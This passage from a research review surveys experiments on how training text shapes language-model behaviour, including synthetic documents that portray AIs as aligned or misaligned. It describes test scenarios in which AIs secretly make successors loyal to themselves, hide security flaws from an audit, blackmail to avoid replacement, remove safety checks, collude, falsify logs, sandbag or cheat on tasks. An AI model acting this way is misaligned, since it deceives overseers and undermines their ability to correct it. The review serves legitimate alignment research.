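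The form of the text also matters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that training on human-written documents with relevant content did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on synthetic instruction-response pairs based on the same content did. People also wrote the chemistry answers that Zhang and colleagues used, but as replies to questions, so the question-and-answer form may matter more than whether a person wrote the text. Most pretraining text does not have that form.

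Mixing in other training data reduces some kinds of spread more than others. Adding an equal amount of web text mostly removed the background bias that Minder, Dumas and colleagues found, and adding ordinary conversations removed nearly all the misalignment that GPT-4o showed without a cue. The misalignment tied to the Python format remained, and the invented chatbots' behaviour became only modestly less accurate when web text made up 80% of the training data. These experiments used different models and measures, but they suggest that varied data weakens habits that apply everywhere and leaves those tied to a name or a context mostly intact. The vermilion effect is an exception, since it appeared even though nearly all the other training text was unrelated, but Sun and colleagues tested for it as soon as the model had learned the text.

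If the same is true of pretraining, stories about scheming AIs would have little effect on the parish letters and ship's logs a base model writes, and more effect on text that resembles the stories. However, only some of these experiments used base models. GPT-3 was a base model when it learned about Pangolin, and so was one version of PaLM 2 when it learned about vermilion. The fish recipes and the Python strings were used to train finished assistants, which already had a default character and safety training that the new examples could disturb.

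## Changing which words introduce a kind of text

Readers who see "Once upon a time" expect a fairy tale. To test how much such an opening affects a base model, researchers can edit the training data so that a different word introduces the same kind of text. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tried this with the base model Olmo-3-7B in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*.

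They edited reasoning traces, texts in which a model works through a problem at length and often checks for mistakes. Olmo's midtraining data includes many traces written by other models, and 83% of them open with "Okay". According to *Mid-Think* (2026), reasoning models such as DeepSeek's and Qwen3 commonly start with "Okay" or "Alright", and new models trained on their output learn to do the same.

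### The opening and the rest

Wang and colleagues divide a model's response to a prompt x into an opening c, usually one or two tokens long, and a continuation y:

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

The first term, p(c | x), is the probability that the model begins with c. The second, p(y | x, c), is the probability that it continues with y after c. In the earlier mixture of roles and topics, c would be further evidence about the source of the text. Prefilling the opening isolates the second term, because the model then continues from c even if it was unlikely to write c itself.

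A very unlikely opening can still have a large effect. "Okay" was on average the 542nd most likely token directly after a mathematics prompt, with a probability of about 1 in 77,000. Yet adding it there raised Olmo's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 42% to 75%. With a paragraph break before the "Okay", accuracy was 78%. The model could evidently solve many more of the problems than it usually did, but it seldom began its responses in a way that led to careful work.

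Not every opening helped. When the researchers put a random token after the paragraph break, accuracy ranged from 33% to 47%. Response length doesn't explain the gain, since some openings led to responses about twice as long as those after "Okay" but less accurate than those with no opening supplied.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics seems to act mostly on the first term. It raised the probability that Olmo would start with a paragraph break and "Okay" from 14% to 65%. The base model got 78% of the problems right when it continued openings written by the retrained model, slightly more than the retrained model alone. The retrained model got only 44% right when it continued the base model's openings. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* similarly separates the mechanisms of reasoning, which can be induced in a base model, from a model's rules for when to use them.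 The persona selection model is a comparable claim about characters.

### Replacing "Okay" with "Chicken"

To test whether the training data gave "Okay" its effect, Wang and colleagues repeated part of Olmo's midtraining three times, starting from the end of pretraining. Each run used the same 10 billion tokens in the same order, apart from the edits. The first run used the original text. For the second, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. For the third, they kept that change and also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in a set of short question-and-answer documents. This made "Okay" common again, but it now introduced quiz questions instead of reasoning.

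They tested each model on MATH-500 with different words supplied after a paragraph break:

| Opening supplied | Original text | "Okay" replaced by "Chicken" | Same, with "Okay" introducing questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Okay | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| Chicken | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| Alright | 30.9% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
| Hmm | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |

These models are less accurate than the released Olmo because they had only a tenth of its midtraining. When the researchers repeated the replacement on the full 100 billion tokens, accuracy with "Chicken" was 77%, compared with 18% for a model trained on the unedited text.

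One problem asks for the factors of ab + 5b + 2a + 10. Given "Chicken" as its first word, the model trained on the original text made up a puzzle about boxes of chicken nuggets. The model trained on the replaced text wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. The new opening also raised accuracy on simpler word problems from 2.2% to 60.6%. It helped much less with coding, where the model trained on the replaced text scored 31.7% with "Chicken" and 29.4% with no opening supplied.

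After the researchers removed "Okay" from the midtraining text, its probability of following the prompt and paragraph break fell from 0.15 to about 5 in 10 million. When they supplied "Okay" themselves, the model reasoned as well as before. In the formula's terms, the edit nearly eliminated p(c | x) and left p(y | x, c) much the same. The model had probably already learned to associate "Okay" with reasoning in pretraining, since "Okay" improved accuracy even before midtraining, when the model's most likely continuation was "so I'm not sure".

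It is harder to explain why the edits also improved accuracy when no opening was supplied, from 13.8% to 23.3% and then 26.7%. The edited models began with a worked solution more often, but Wang and colleagues don't claim that this caused the improvement. They trained only one model on each version of the text, so some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, though the effect of "Chicken" is much too large for chance to be a serious concern.

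### Total frequency and frequency in a position

Accuracy with "Okay" fell from 38.3% in the second model to 0.2% in the third, even though the word appeared in the third model's midtraining text and not in the second's. The total number of times the word occurs therefore doesn't explain the drop. On the factoring problem, the third model ignored the expression and wrote a question about a different equation, followed by an answer.

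The result for "Hmm" might seem to suggest that frequency in a position doesn't matter either. "Hmm" opens only 13 of the 148,607 traces, but it worked about as well as "Okay". The explanation is probably that the two terms in the formula depend on different counts. How likely a model is to open with a word depends on how many traces open with that word. What the model writes next depends on how many of the texts with that word in that position are traces. Bayes' rule connects the two:

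p(trace | word) = p(word | trace) × p(trace) / p(word)

All probabilities here refer to the same position, such as the start of a paragraph. Suppose "Okay" opens 800 traces and 200 other texts, while "Hmm" opens four traces and one other text. "Okay" is 200 times as common, but for both words, 80% of the texts they open are traces. If someone then adds 9,000 quiz questions that begin with "Okay", the word becomes ten times as common, and only 8% of the texts it opens are traces. These numbers are invented, but the third model's training data changed in the same direction.

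This is consistent with the corpus studies, where the best predictor was how often a subject and object occurred together. That measure already includes some context, whereas a count of "Okay" across the whole corpus doesn't show what the word introduces.

A word that is new to the role needs a fair number of examples. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, starting from a checkpoint that had not yet been trained on the main collections of reasoning traces. This time they replaced "Okay" with "Chicken" only at the start of traces and of paragraphs within them. When traces made up 0.55% of the training tokens, the edit affected about 1,500 places, and accuracy with "Chicken" rose from 1.1% to 11.7%, well below the 19.0% for "Okay". When traces made up 10%, the edit affected about 28,000 places, and accuracy was about 26% with either word. "Hmm" needed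 far fewer examples in Olmo's traces, presumably because people already write it when they are thinking something over.

The SmolLM3 results also most clearly separate the effect of a word's total frequency from that of its frequency in a particular position. Most of the model's traces open with a tag that marks the start of reasoning, followed by "Okay". When the researchers made "Okay" introduce questions, they changed only paragraphs that began with a question label. In the version with more traces, accuracy with "Okay" after a paragraph break fell to 2.4%, but after the tag it was still 25.0%. Both tests used the same model and the same word, so the word's total frequency can't explain the difference.

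Wang and colleagues also replaced "Alright", which opens about 6% of Olmo's traces, with "Duck". "Duck" raised accuracy to 35.3%, close to the 37.1% for "Alright". They then made "Alright" introduce one-letter answers to flashcard questions, and accuracy with "Alright" fell to 6.5%, while "Okay" and "Hmm" still worked. A word can therefore lead into a trace even if most traces don't begin with it.

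### Chickens, ducks and geese

"Chicken" mostly kept its ordinary meaning. After the replacement, the model continued "She roasted the chicken" with a salad and a sauce, and still described a chicken as a bird. However, it continued "Dinner was almost ready. Chicken" with "I'm going to go get my coat", as if the word meant "Okay". It made this mistake in about half of the tests where "Chicken" began a sentence within a paragraph, and also after blank lines. The researchers had replaced "okay" in those positions too, so these mistakes would be expected if the model had learned a separate use for each position. "Vermilion" spread to sand and skin after brief training on a single strange text. One possible reason for the difference is that Olmo's midtraining data still contained ordinary sentences about chickens.

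The researchers also tested an instruction in the prompt, without supplying an opening for the response. They replaced "step by step" throughout the midtraining text with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game. Accuracy after "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6% to 17%, slightly above the 15% for "Think step by step". An instruction can therefore help a model reason without describing how to reason.

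But the effect was much smaller than that of "Chicken". Accuracy after "Think step by step" also rose from 12%, even though the edit had removed the phrase from the midtraining text. So part of the gain for "duck duck goose" may have come from whatever made the other edited models better at mathematics without an opening.

Whether a word prompted reasoning also seemed to depend on its position in the response. Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of each of the first six paragraphs in turn. Accuracy was 69% to 71% when the word opened the first or second paragraph, 23% to 30% when it opened a later one, and 38% without it. By the third paragraph, the model may have started on an answer, so a change of style could only interrupt it.

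### Comparing activations with training documents

The researchers looked for a link between these openings and the training documents in the model's activations. They collected activations from about 12,700 documents, including reasoning traces, ordinary mathematics, code, web pages and short question-and-answer texts. As Olmo wrote a response, they found the ten most similar sets of activations from these documents and counted how many came from each source.

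When "Chicken" was supplied, the share from reasoning traces rose from 36% in the model trained on the original text to 79% in the model trained on the replaced text, and accuracy rose from 2% to 37.5%. The share for "Okay" was almost the same in both models, at 79% and 77%. These figures suggest that, after training on the replaced text, "Chicken" leads the model into a similar internal state to "Okay". Wang and colleagues point out that the figures don't show which training documents caused the behaviour.

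Similarity to texts about reasoning also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. When the released Olmo began with "Problem", its activations became more like those for synthetic texts that explain how to approach a problem, but its accuracy was 6.3%. In one example, the model restated the task, gave a rationale and listed the steps, but never calculated the answer.

The same measure helps explain why the position of "Okay" matters. In every paragraph the researchers tried, inserting the word initially made the activations more similar to those for reasoning traces. The increase lasted for at least 128 tokens when they inserted it in the first or second paragraph, but soon faded in later ones. In ordinary web documents with a paragraph that began with "Okay", the share of neighbours from reasoning traces fell from 79% at the word itself to 5% within eight tokens, so the words that follow can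 quickly cancel its effect.

### A kind of text is not a character

These experiments are good evidence that a base model can learn a way of writing and, partly separately, which words introduce it. But a reasoning trace is a type of document with a recognisable manner. Checking phrases appeared in 97% of Olmo's responses that began with "Okay", compared with 5% of those that began with "To". A habit of checking arithmetic is not a persona under the definition that requires consistent values across a speaker's documents, although one could call it the persona of a careful student.

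The results are also likely to be strongest for text as uniform as these traces. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B among those they tried, which may reflect differences in its training data. Writing about AI has no standard first word, so a model probably relies on many weaker signs, and changing one of them should have less effect.

The same method could help show whether a label such as "Robot:" introduces a treacherous character or only the kind of story in which robots rebel. Researchers could swap the labels "Robot:" and "Butler:" in stories about treacherous robots, retrain the model, and have it write the butler's letters to his tailor. The model would have learned which label introduces a plot if the butler schemed only in stories, but something closer to a character if he also schemed in the letters.

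## Adding documents about AI during pretraining

Tice and colleagues tested self-fulfilling misalignment, the idea that training on writing about bad AIs makes models behave badly. They changed how often AI came up in the training data and how the AIs in it behaved, whereas replacing "Okay" with "Chicken" changed which word introduced a kind of text.

The researchers trained most of their models from scratch instead of continuing to train a finished one. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. This is less than a tenth of the data used in Olmo 3's pretraining. The new documents made up only about 1% of the training data, a far more realistic share than in the fine-tuning experiments. A full run cost about $35,000, and they could afford only one for each version of the data.

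### Four versions of the data

The baseline model was trained on the unfiltered corpus. For the second version, a program removed documents about AI. Some terms, such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" and "large language models", excluded a document on their own, while a word like "robot" counted only if a word like "kills" appeared too. The researchers aimed for a list that would catch all 230 examples of hostile machines in a labelled sample, and they accepted many false positives. The program removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, including a good deal of ordinary writing about machine learning, so the filtered corpus contained much less about AI of any kind, not only less about bad AIs. Repeated documents from the rest of the corpus replaced the removed data.

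For the other two versions, the researchers kept the whole corpus and added synthetic documents. They started from 2,671 scenarios in which an AI has to choose between two actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to itself. For each scenario, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which the AI makes the good choice and about as many in which it makes the bad one. The documents were lecture transcripts, news stories, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and summaries of imaginary films. In one document, a monitoring AI finds a security flaw in another AI's code and reports it. In its counterpart, the monitor calls the code safe to avoid an audit.

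The instructions for these documents were to explain how the AI's preferences led to its decision and why it rejected the alternative. The documents therefore describe a type of character with stable preferences, as well as mentioning AI and deception together. They are a fair test of whether such text affects behaviour, but a poor test of which of these two features is responsible for any effect.

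### Choosing between two options

The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from published material on AI safety. The documents used the same scenarios as 2,671 of the questions, which came from essays, blogs and podcasts. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and Tice and colleagues left them without matching documents to see whether any effect would extend to new questions.

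Every prompt for a base model began with "You are an artificial intelligence (AI)", described the situation and asked for the letter of one of two options. The researchers used four wordings, each with the options in both orders, and averaged the eight results. To check the questions, they tested them on GPT-5.2, which chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when answering as a helpful and honest assistant and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

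The prompt fixes both the role and the topic in the earlier formula, so the result is close to a pure behaviour rate for AI characters. The corpus counts and free samples did not isolate this rate.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% |
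| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Misaligned documents after midtraining | 73.5% | 67.9% |
| Aligned documents after midtraining | 0.9% | 0.6% |

The standard errors are about two percentage points or less, but they only measure how much the rate varied between the eight prompts, not how much it might vary if someone trained the same model again. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that training is fairly stable from one run to the next, which is more reassuring for the large differences in the table than for the small ones.

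Random guessing would produce the misaligned choice 50% of the time, so the baseline's 45% is close to no preference. Always picking the first option would also score exactly 50%, because the researchers averaged over both orders. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to answer by position, so some of its gap from the filtered model may come from its answers depending less on the options' content. The rise to 51% with misaligned documents throughout could reflect little more than guessing. Those documents made no difference on the held-out questions.

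The other results are much harder to dismiss, because guessing would not produce 73.5% or 0.9%. Both sets of documents also covered the same dilemmas at about the same length, so models that had learned only that AI and deception are common subjects should have made similar choices.

Adding aligned documents lowered the misalignment rate much more than filtering out bad material did, even though it increased the amount of text about AI and deception. Doing both lowered the rate to 4.2% on the matching questions, compared with 9.2% for adding documents alone, but most of that difference disappeared after post-training.

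### More documents, smaller effect

The models with documents throughout training saw about 5.5 billion synthetic tokens. The models in the last four rows of the table saw about 500 million. These were either spread over midtraining or placed in a final stage of a billion tokens, half of which were repeated from midtraining. The smaller amounts had larger effects on the base models, in both directions.

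The comparison is especially odd for the misaligned documents. Two models had the same share of them in midtraining, but one had also trained on 5 billion tokens of them beforehand. That model made fewer misaligned choices, 50.8% compared with 67.2%. Its rate fell during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the share of misaligned documents hadn't changed. Tice and colleagues found no obvious fault in their set-up and have no explanation. Each version had only one run, so chance may have played some part.

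Total frequency is a bad predictor here. How recently the documents appeared seems to matter more, at least for a base model tested immediately afterwards.

Tice and colleagues then post-trained each model on about 2.15 million example conversations, followed by pairs of better and worse answers. After this, with no role stated in the prompt, the misalignment rate on the matching questions was 13.2% with aligned documents throughout, 15.2% with aligned documents added late and 24.2% with aligned documents in midtraining only. Adding the documents throughout was no longer worse than adding them late. Misaligned documents throughout now left the model less misaligned than the baseline, at 26.9% against 34.9%, perhaps because examples of bad conduct help the model learn in later training that such conduct is bad.

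*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* gives stronger evidence that starting early can matter. Minder and colleagues inserted short comments into about a tenth of the documents in a corpus. In each comment, an assistant character judged the preceding text in the first person, using a written set of values. They then tested finished models on dilemmas, such as whether an AI that finds faked results in a trial of a life-saving drug should report them. Models trained with these comments from the start of pretraining made better choices than models that had them only in midtraining. The advantage was about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points for one with 3 billion parameters and five times as much training text. Adding comments only in midtraining did not improve choices on these dilemmas.

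Tice and colleagues also got their best post-trained results on an unfiltered corpus when they spread the documents throughout training, so these findings don't flatly contradict theirs. But the findings do make it risky to conclude from the base models that a developer can add all the documents in the last 1% of training.

### Does the effect depend on the role?

The base-model results cannot show whether the documents affected only AI characters or all characters, because every prompt named an AI as the speaker. The tests after post-training give slightly better evidence. Tice and colleagues asked each finished model the questions with no role stated, and again after a system prompt such as "You are an AI assistant." If the documents changed the model's predictions about AIs in particular, they should have a stronger effect when the prompt names that role.

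The rates below are for the held-out questions, with the published standard errors. Tice and colleagues don't use these rates to test role dependence, so the differences and error estimates that follow were calculated for this report from their figures.

| Training data | No role stated | "You are an AI assistant." | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 29.2% ± 1.9 | 38.8% ± 1.8 | +9.6 |
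| Filtered | 24.6% ± 1.1 | 25.7% ± 1.4 | +1.1 |
| Misaligned documents after midtraining | 39.0% ± 1.7 | 42.6% ± 2.4 | +3.6 |
| Aligned documents after midtraining | 12.6% ± 0.6 | 13.5% ± 0.9 | +0.9 |

The first two rows support the persona explanation. Naming the AI role raised the misalignment rate by 9.6 points in the model trained on ordinary text about AI, but by only 1.1 points in the model trained with most of that text removed. This 8.5-point gap would have a standard error of about 3.2 points if the four errors were independent, so it is probably more than noise from the wording of the prompts. On the questions with matching documents, the gap was smaller, at 5.5 points with a standard error of about 3 points.

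The third row shows the opposite pattern. Compared with the unfiltered model, adding misaligned documents late in training raised the rate by 9.8 points when the prompt stated no role and by only 3.8 points when it named an AI. The 6-point gap has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so it could easily be due to chance. If it is real, it would suggest a broader effect that doesn't depend on the prompt naming an AI.

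A role-bound effect could also produce this pattern. When the prompt names no role, the model must infer whom the question addresses, and half a billion tokens about AIs in such dilemmas would make it more likely to infer an AI. In the formula's terms, the documents may have raised the role weight of the AI, so that adding the label has less effect. The chat format already implies an assistant, and many of the scenarios mention "your developers" or "your successor model". The column with no role stated is therefore a weaker version of the AI role, not a human one.

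Both findings also depend heavily on one model. Of the eleven models in this part of the study, only the unfiltered one changed by more than about 4 points when the prompt named an AI. If its 38.8% were a few points too high, the evidence for both a role-bound effect and a broad one would be weaker. The unfiltered model also chose answers by their position more often than the others did. If naming an AI in the prompt made it do so even more often, its rate would have moved towards 50% for reasons unrelated to character.

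Results from three public models, which the researchers tested for comparison, are another reason for caution. Adding the same line *lowered* the misalignment rate of Llama-2 7B from 42.8% to 26.4%, of OLMo-2 from 11.7% to 7.9% and of OLMo-3 from 11.4% to 10.2%, though their training text presumably also contained plenty of ordinary writing about AI. A finished model's associations with "AI assistant" evidently depend a great deal on its post-training.

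### A missing human

None of the prompts gave a model a human role. Even the separate personality questions for base models began with a statement that the speaker was an AI system. The study therefore does not compare AI and human speakers.

The comparison would not be very hard to make. A scenario about designing one's successor model makes no sense for a person, but others would need only small changes. One describes an adviser in a hospital who has earned the staff's trust, favours a treatment outside their authority, and could present it as within that authority. A junior doctor could face the same choice. If training on the misaligned documents also made the model more likely to say the doctor would overstep, it would have learned something broader than how AIs behave. Tice and colleagues have released the models and the questions, so anyone with modest computing resources could run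 the comparison.

Minder and colleagues come closer to varying the speaker, but they do so in the training text rather than in the test. When they replaced the first-person comments with third-person ones in their smaller model's training text, the model did about as well on questions about the written values as a model trained with no comments. Summaries of the documents did no better. If frequent mentions of good values in the corpus were enough, third-person comments should have worked too.

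Part of this may simply be because their post-training data also had the assistant comment in the first person, so the first-person comments looked more like what the model would later have to write. Minder and colleagues think this match is essential. The gain on the dilemmas appeared only when post-training used answers in the same character's voice, while using the same marker to introduce the assistant made little difference. The result supports the persona explanation, but for a character that developers had carefully set up in both pretraining and post-training.

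Documents can also change how an AI behaves without describing an AI's character. *Social Priors* (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the people who use AI, and this changed how far the models trusted and cooperated with others. Documents about misaligned AIs produced a different pattern. Directions in the activations associated with personas tracked the changes caused by the documents about users, but did not explain them causally. Some of what looks like a new persona in these experiments could therefore be a new belief about the situation, just as a shop assistant who hears that most customers steal may become more watchful without becoming a nastier person.

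### Kind AIs in old novels

Tice and colleagues also tried to improve the models with fiction. They added 5,219 stories to a filtered model's midtraining data, all rewritten from public-domain works to include a good AI. In one, Huckleberry Finn gets a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The stories totaled 881 million tokens. Only 500 million tokens of aligned documents had reduced a filtered model's misalignment rate from 30.9% to 2.3%, but the researchers describe the results with fiction as negative.

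This is evidence against the simplest frequency account, in which a model behaves better the more often its training text pairs AI with good behaviour. But token counts don't measure how often an AI behaves well in the text. The rewritten works average about 169,000 tokens each, and much of that text is about other things, such as the river in *Huckleberry Finn*, while the aligned documents describe an AI's decision from beginning to end. Kind acts by an AI may well have been rarer in the stories, despite the larger number of tokens.

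The result also fits poorly with the persona explanation. A persona should have consistent values, so a model that learned from 5,000 stories that AIs are loyal and kind should also predict that an AI will be honest with its developers. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with 6.9 billion parameters may be unable to generalize from low-stakes fiction to high-stakes dilemmas. They may be right, but then the aligned documents taught the model something narrower than good character.

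The stories in *Story Imprinting* had much stronger effects, even though their characters were human. Some of them taught the Assistant to turn harmful after an insult. Those stories were about one person asking another for help, as a user does in a chat. A story about a raft trip with a loyal AI resembles neither a chat nor a question about designing one's successor. The two sets of stories are hard to compare directly, though, because the models in *Story Imprinting* were also far larger and were fine-tuned on the stories.

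### An invented character

Another set of 28,872 stories (346 million tokens) featured a character the model had never encountered, whose name was a new token that the researchers call the "special token". The stories were set in many places and periods, and in them the character acted on a list of good principles. When the prompt began by telling the model that it was this character, the model had a lower misalignment rate than the unfiltered model.

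The name had no earlier associations, so any effect must come from how the stories portray the character. Tice and colleagues treat this as some evidence that a model can learn an alignment prior for a persona other than the AI assistant. However, the comparison favors the model trained on the stories, because it also trained on the filtered corpus, and filtering alone had already lowered the rate from 45% to 31%. It also did much worse than the model trained on the aligned documents. As a better test, the researchers propose writing documents about the new character in the same way as the aligned ones, so that only the name differs.

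*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), by some of the same researchers, uses a new token for the opposite purpose. Its documents connect bad AI behaviour with a "quarantine" token, and combine 500 behaviours per topic with different document types, such as a podcast transcript about AIs that seek power. Researchers who use such methods hope that a model will associate the misconduct with the token and not with its ordinary assistant persona. According to Baines and colleagues, whose experiments are described below, this kind of midtraining can influence which traits a model picks up from later training, but the results are sensitive to the training settings and to cues in the context.

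### Personality scores

If the aligned documents gave the model's AI character better values, the change should also appear in its answers to questions unrelated to AI safety. Tice and colleagues tested this with a personality questionnaire of about 8,000 questions. In one, someone asks whether it would be all right to destroy a rival's business in revenge. Two of the four answers recommend talking it over or improving one's own service, and the other two recommend hacking and malicious rumours.

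The base model trained with aligned documents scored lower than the unfiltered one on Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The models hardly differed on the five broad traits that psychologists most often use (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Tice and colleagues conclude that the documents may have a fairly narrow effect on general personality. One wouldn't expect documents about honest AIs to make a model more extraverted, so the lack of change in that trait is weak evidence of a narrow effect. Agreeableness and conscientiousness are more closely related to what the documents describe, and they didn't change much either. Post-training removed most of the differences between the models.

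The filtered model made fewer misaligned choices in the AI scenarios than the unfiltered one but scored worse on the darker traits, so filtering did not simply make the AI character nicer. Tice and colleagues suspect that the filtered model had learned little about how an AI system should behave, and that its answers were therefore closer to random.

Personality scores can also change when nobody has added a character to the training data. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) trained eleven copies of Llama-3-8B on text from different fields, such as law, patents, biomedicine and classic literature. Each collection had 68.6 million tokens, so the amount of text could not explain any differences. The copies had different profiles on a multiple-choice test of the same five broad traits.

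The researchers attribute the traits to the style of the text. For example, a corpus with many imperatives was associated with a higher extraversion score. A manual full of instructions such as "Press the red button" has no outgoing narrator, so this would be a change in personality score without a persona in the stricter sense. The researchers call the link causal, but the collections differ in subject, style and authorship, and eleven collections are too few to separate the effects of each.

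The extra training also did some harm. The copy meant to be a health adviser got 62% of the health questions right in a standard knowledge test, compared with 70% for the original Llama. A model that has become slightly worse at multiple-choice questions may also answer a personality test differently. A shift of a few points on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model has acquired a new character, and so are the small shifts that Tice and colleagues found.

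### Questions that resemble the documents

The most obvious objection to the main result is that the documents contained the answers. For each of the 2,671 matching questions, the model had trained on thousands of texts about the same dilemma, and the texts explained which action the AI chose. Its answers to these questions therefore don't necessarily show that its judgment improved.

Tice and colleagues can point to the held-out questions, where aligned documents throughout training cut the misalignment rate from 40% to 6%, a proportionally larger reduction than on the matching questions. Misaligned documents added late in training raised the rate by about 28 percentage points on both sets. Having seen the same scenario apparently made almost no difference, which rules out simple memorising of answers.

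A broader form of the objection still applies. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, and both deal with deception, oversight and the pursuit of power by AI systems. A model could learn that the AI in such texts reports the problem to its supervisors, and apply that to similar new questions, without expecting AIs to be honest anywhere else. The researchers say that the resemblance between documents and questions may be the main reason the documents did so much better than the fiction. The modest changes in personality scores are consistent with that.

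In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what such documents need to contain. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships, and midtrained models on documents about clerks who follow a charter. They then fine-tuned the models on examples that demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, and tested whether the models followed the other two. GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, followed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the charter documents. For the smaller Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%.

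Many of the documents showed a clerk applying the two clauses to a particular case. When the researchers replaced these with the same amount of text that only described clerks as following the clauses, both models improved less. Descriptions of an AI were less useful than examples of what it did. This may help explain why the documents by Tice and colleagues, each of which works through a decision, had a strong effect. It also suggests that a model learns less about an AI's general character from such texts than their writers intend.

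### What later training leaves in place

The effects of the aligned documents lasted through further training on unrelated material. Misalignment rates stayed about the same after Tice and colleagues trained the finished models on another 729 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. But all four main models showed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips about extreme sports. One model that had trained on billions of tokens about well-behaved AIs recommended absolute censorship as the fastest way to unite the world.

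Baines and colleagues found that very few examples can reverse a tendency learned in midtraining. They fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the highest profit favoured the same crew. Afterwards, when the two conflicted, a model midtrained on the charter chose the charter's crew 90% of the time. When they repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%, although midtraining had included 190 million tokens of documents and related text. A larger test by OpenAI also found that effects of this kind tended to fade after training on reasoning.

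In ordinary conversation, the model that now chose profit recalled the charter's clauses about as well as before and mentioned them about as often. It also still described itself as the sort of clerk who would put following rules ahead of making money. An experimenter who measured only how often the charter came up, or only the model's stated values, would have missed the change in its choices.

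## Keeping the subject and changing the message

Researchers can train two copies of a language model on documents that share a subject but carry opposite messages about it, then compare the copies. As an analogy, suppose one town's newspaper runs stories about honest bankers for a year, while the next town's paper runs stories about crooked ones. People in both towns will think about banking more than they used to, but only those in the second town should start to distrust their bank.

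As with the two sets of takeover stories in the earlier example, similar effects would suggest that the shared subject caused them, while different effects would suggest that what the documents said about the character mattered. The comparison also needs a third copy of the model, trained on the same number of documents about something else, since the first two might behave alike only because the documents had no effect on either.

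Let A be the share of test scenarios in which a model behaves well after training on documents about well-behaved AIs, M the share after documents about badly behaved AIs, and U the share after unrelated documents. Then

effect of the message = A − M

effect of the misaligned documents = M − U

In an invented example, U is 60%, A is 72% and M is 70%. The misaligned documents improved conduct by 10 points and the aligned documents by 12, so the subject alone could account for 10 of those 12 points and the message for the other two. If M were 48% instead, the misaligned documents would have worsened conduct by as much as the aligned documents improved it, so the message would matter a great deal and the subject would have no visible effect of its own.

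### Three runs at OpenAI

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment close to this design. Tomek Korbak and eight colleagues started with a model that had finished ordinary pretraining and was about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the synthetic documents (about 340 million tokens) that Tice and colleagues had made about well-behaved AIs, and a second copy on the same number of documents about badly behaved AIs. A third copy skipped this stage. The researchers mixed in no other text.

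All three copies then had the same reasoning training: fine-tuning on examples, and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question-answering tasks with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the effects of the documents. The finished models did about equally well on tests of science and programming, so a difference in ability shouldn't explain any difference in how they behave.

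The message made a clear difference on the multiple-choice questions by Tice and colleagues. The model trained on aligned documents did best, the one trained on neither kind of document came second, and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst. But the gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found, and all three models chose the aligned option much more often than theirs had. The gaps were even smaller on the held-out questions.

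The researchers then gave the models seven chat tests that were less like the documents. One measured compliance with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. In another, the models continued real ChatGPT conversations, selected because they tended to produce deceptive replies. A third, the Alignment Generalization Benchmark, presented difficult tradeoffs in twelve fields, such as health and law, and scored the answers for concern about people's long-term wellbeing. In a fourth, the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The other three were a set of questions about the model's own goals, a test for emergent misalignment, and a test that gave the model chances to remove safety checks.

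Both models trained on documents did at least as well as the baseline on all seven tests, and they scored about the same as each other on five. The model trained on aligned documents behaved better than the one trained on misaligned documents on the blackmail test, but worse on the Alignment Generalization Benchmark.

Finally, the researchers tested the models as agents on multi-step tasks. In some tests, the models could secretly break rules or underperform on purpose. In others, they were given impossible coding problems that they could pass only by cheating. The model trained on aligned documents did best on tests for colluding with another AI and falsifying logs, but worst on a test that required checking a long document. Averaged over all the agent tests, the three models did not differ significantly.

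### The case for salience

OpenAI suggests that the documents may have improved chat behaviour by making alignment more salient, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. A model trained on 230,000 stories about AIs facing alignment-related choices may be quicker to notice when it faces one. This could help it behave well even if most of the AIs in the stories behaved badly, just as reading accident reports can make a driver more careful.

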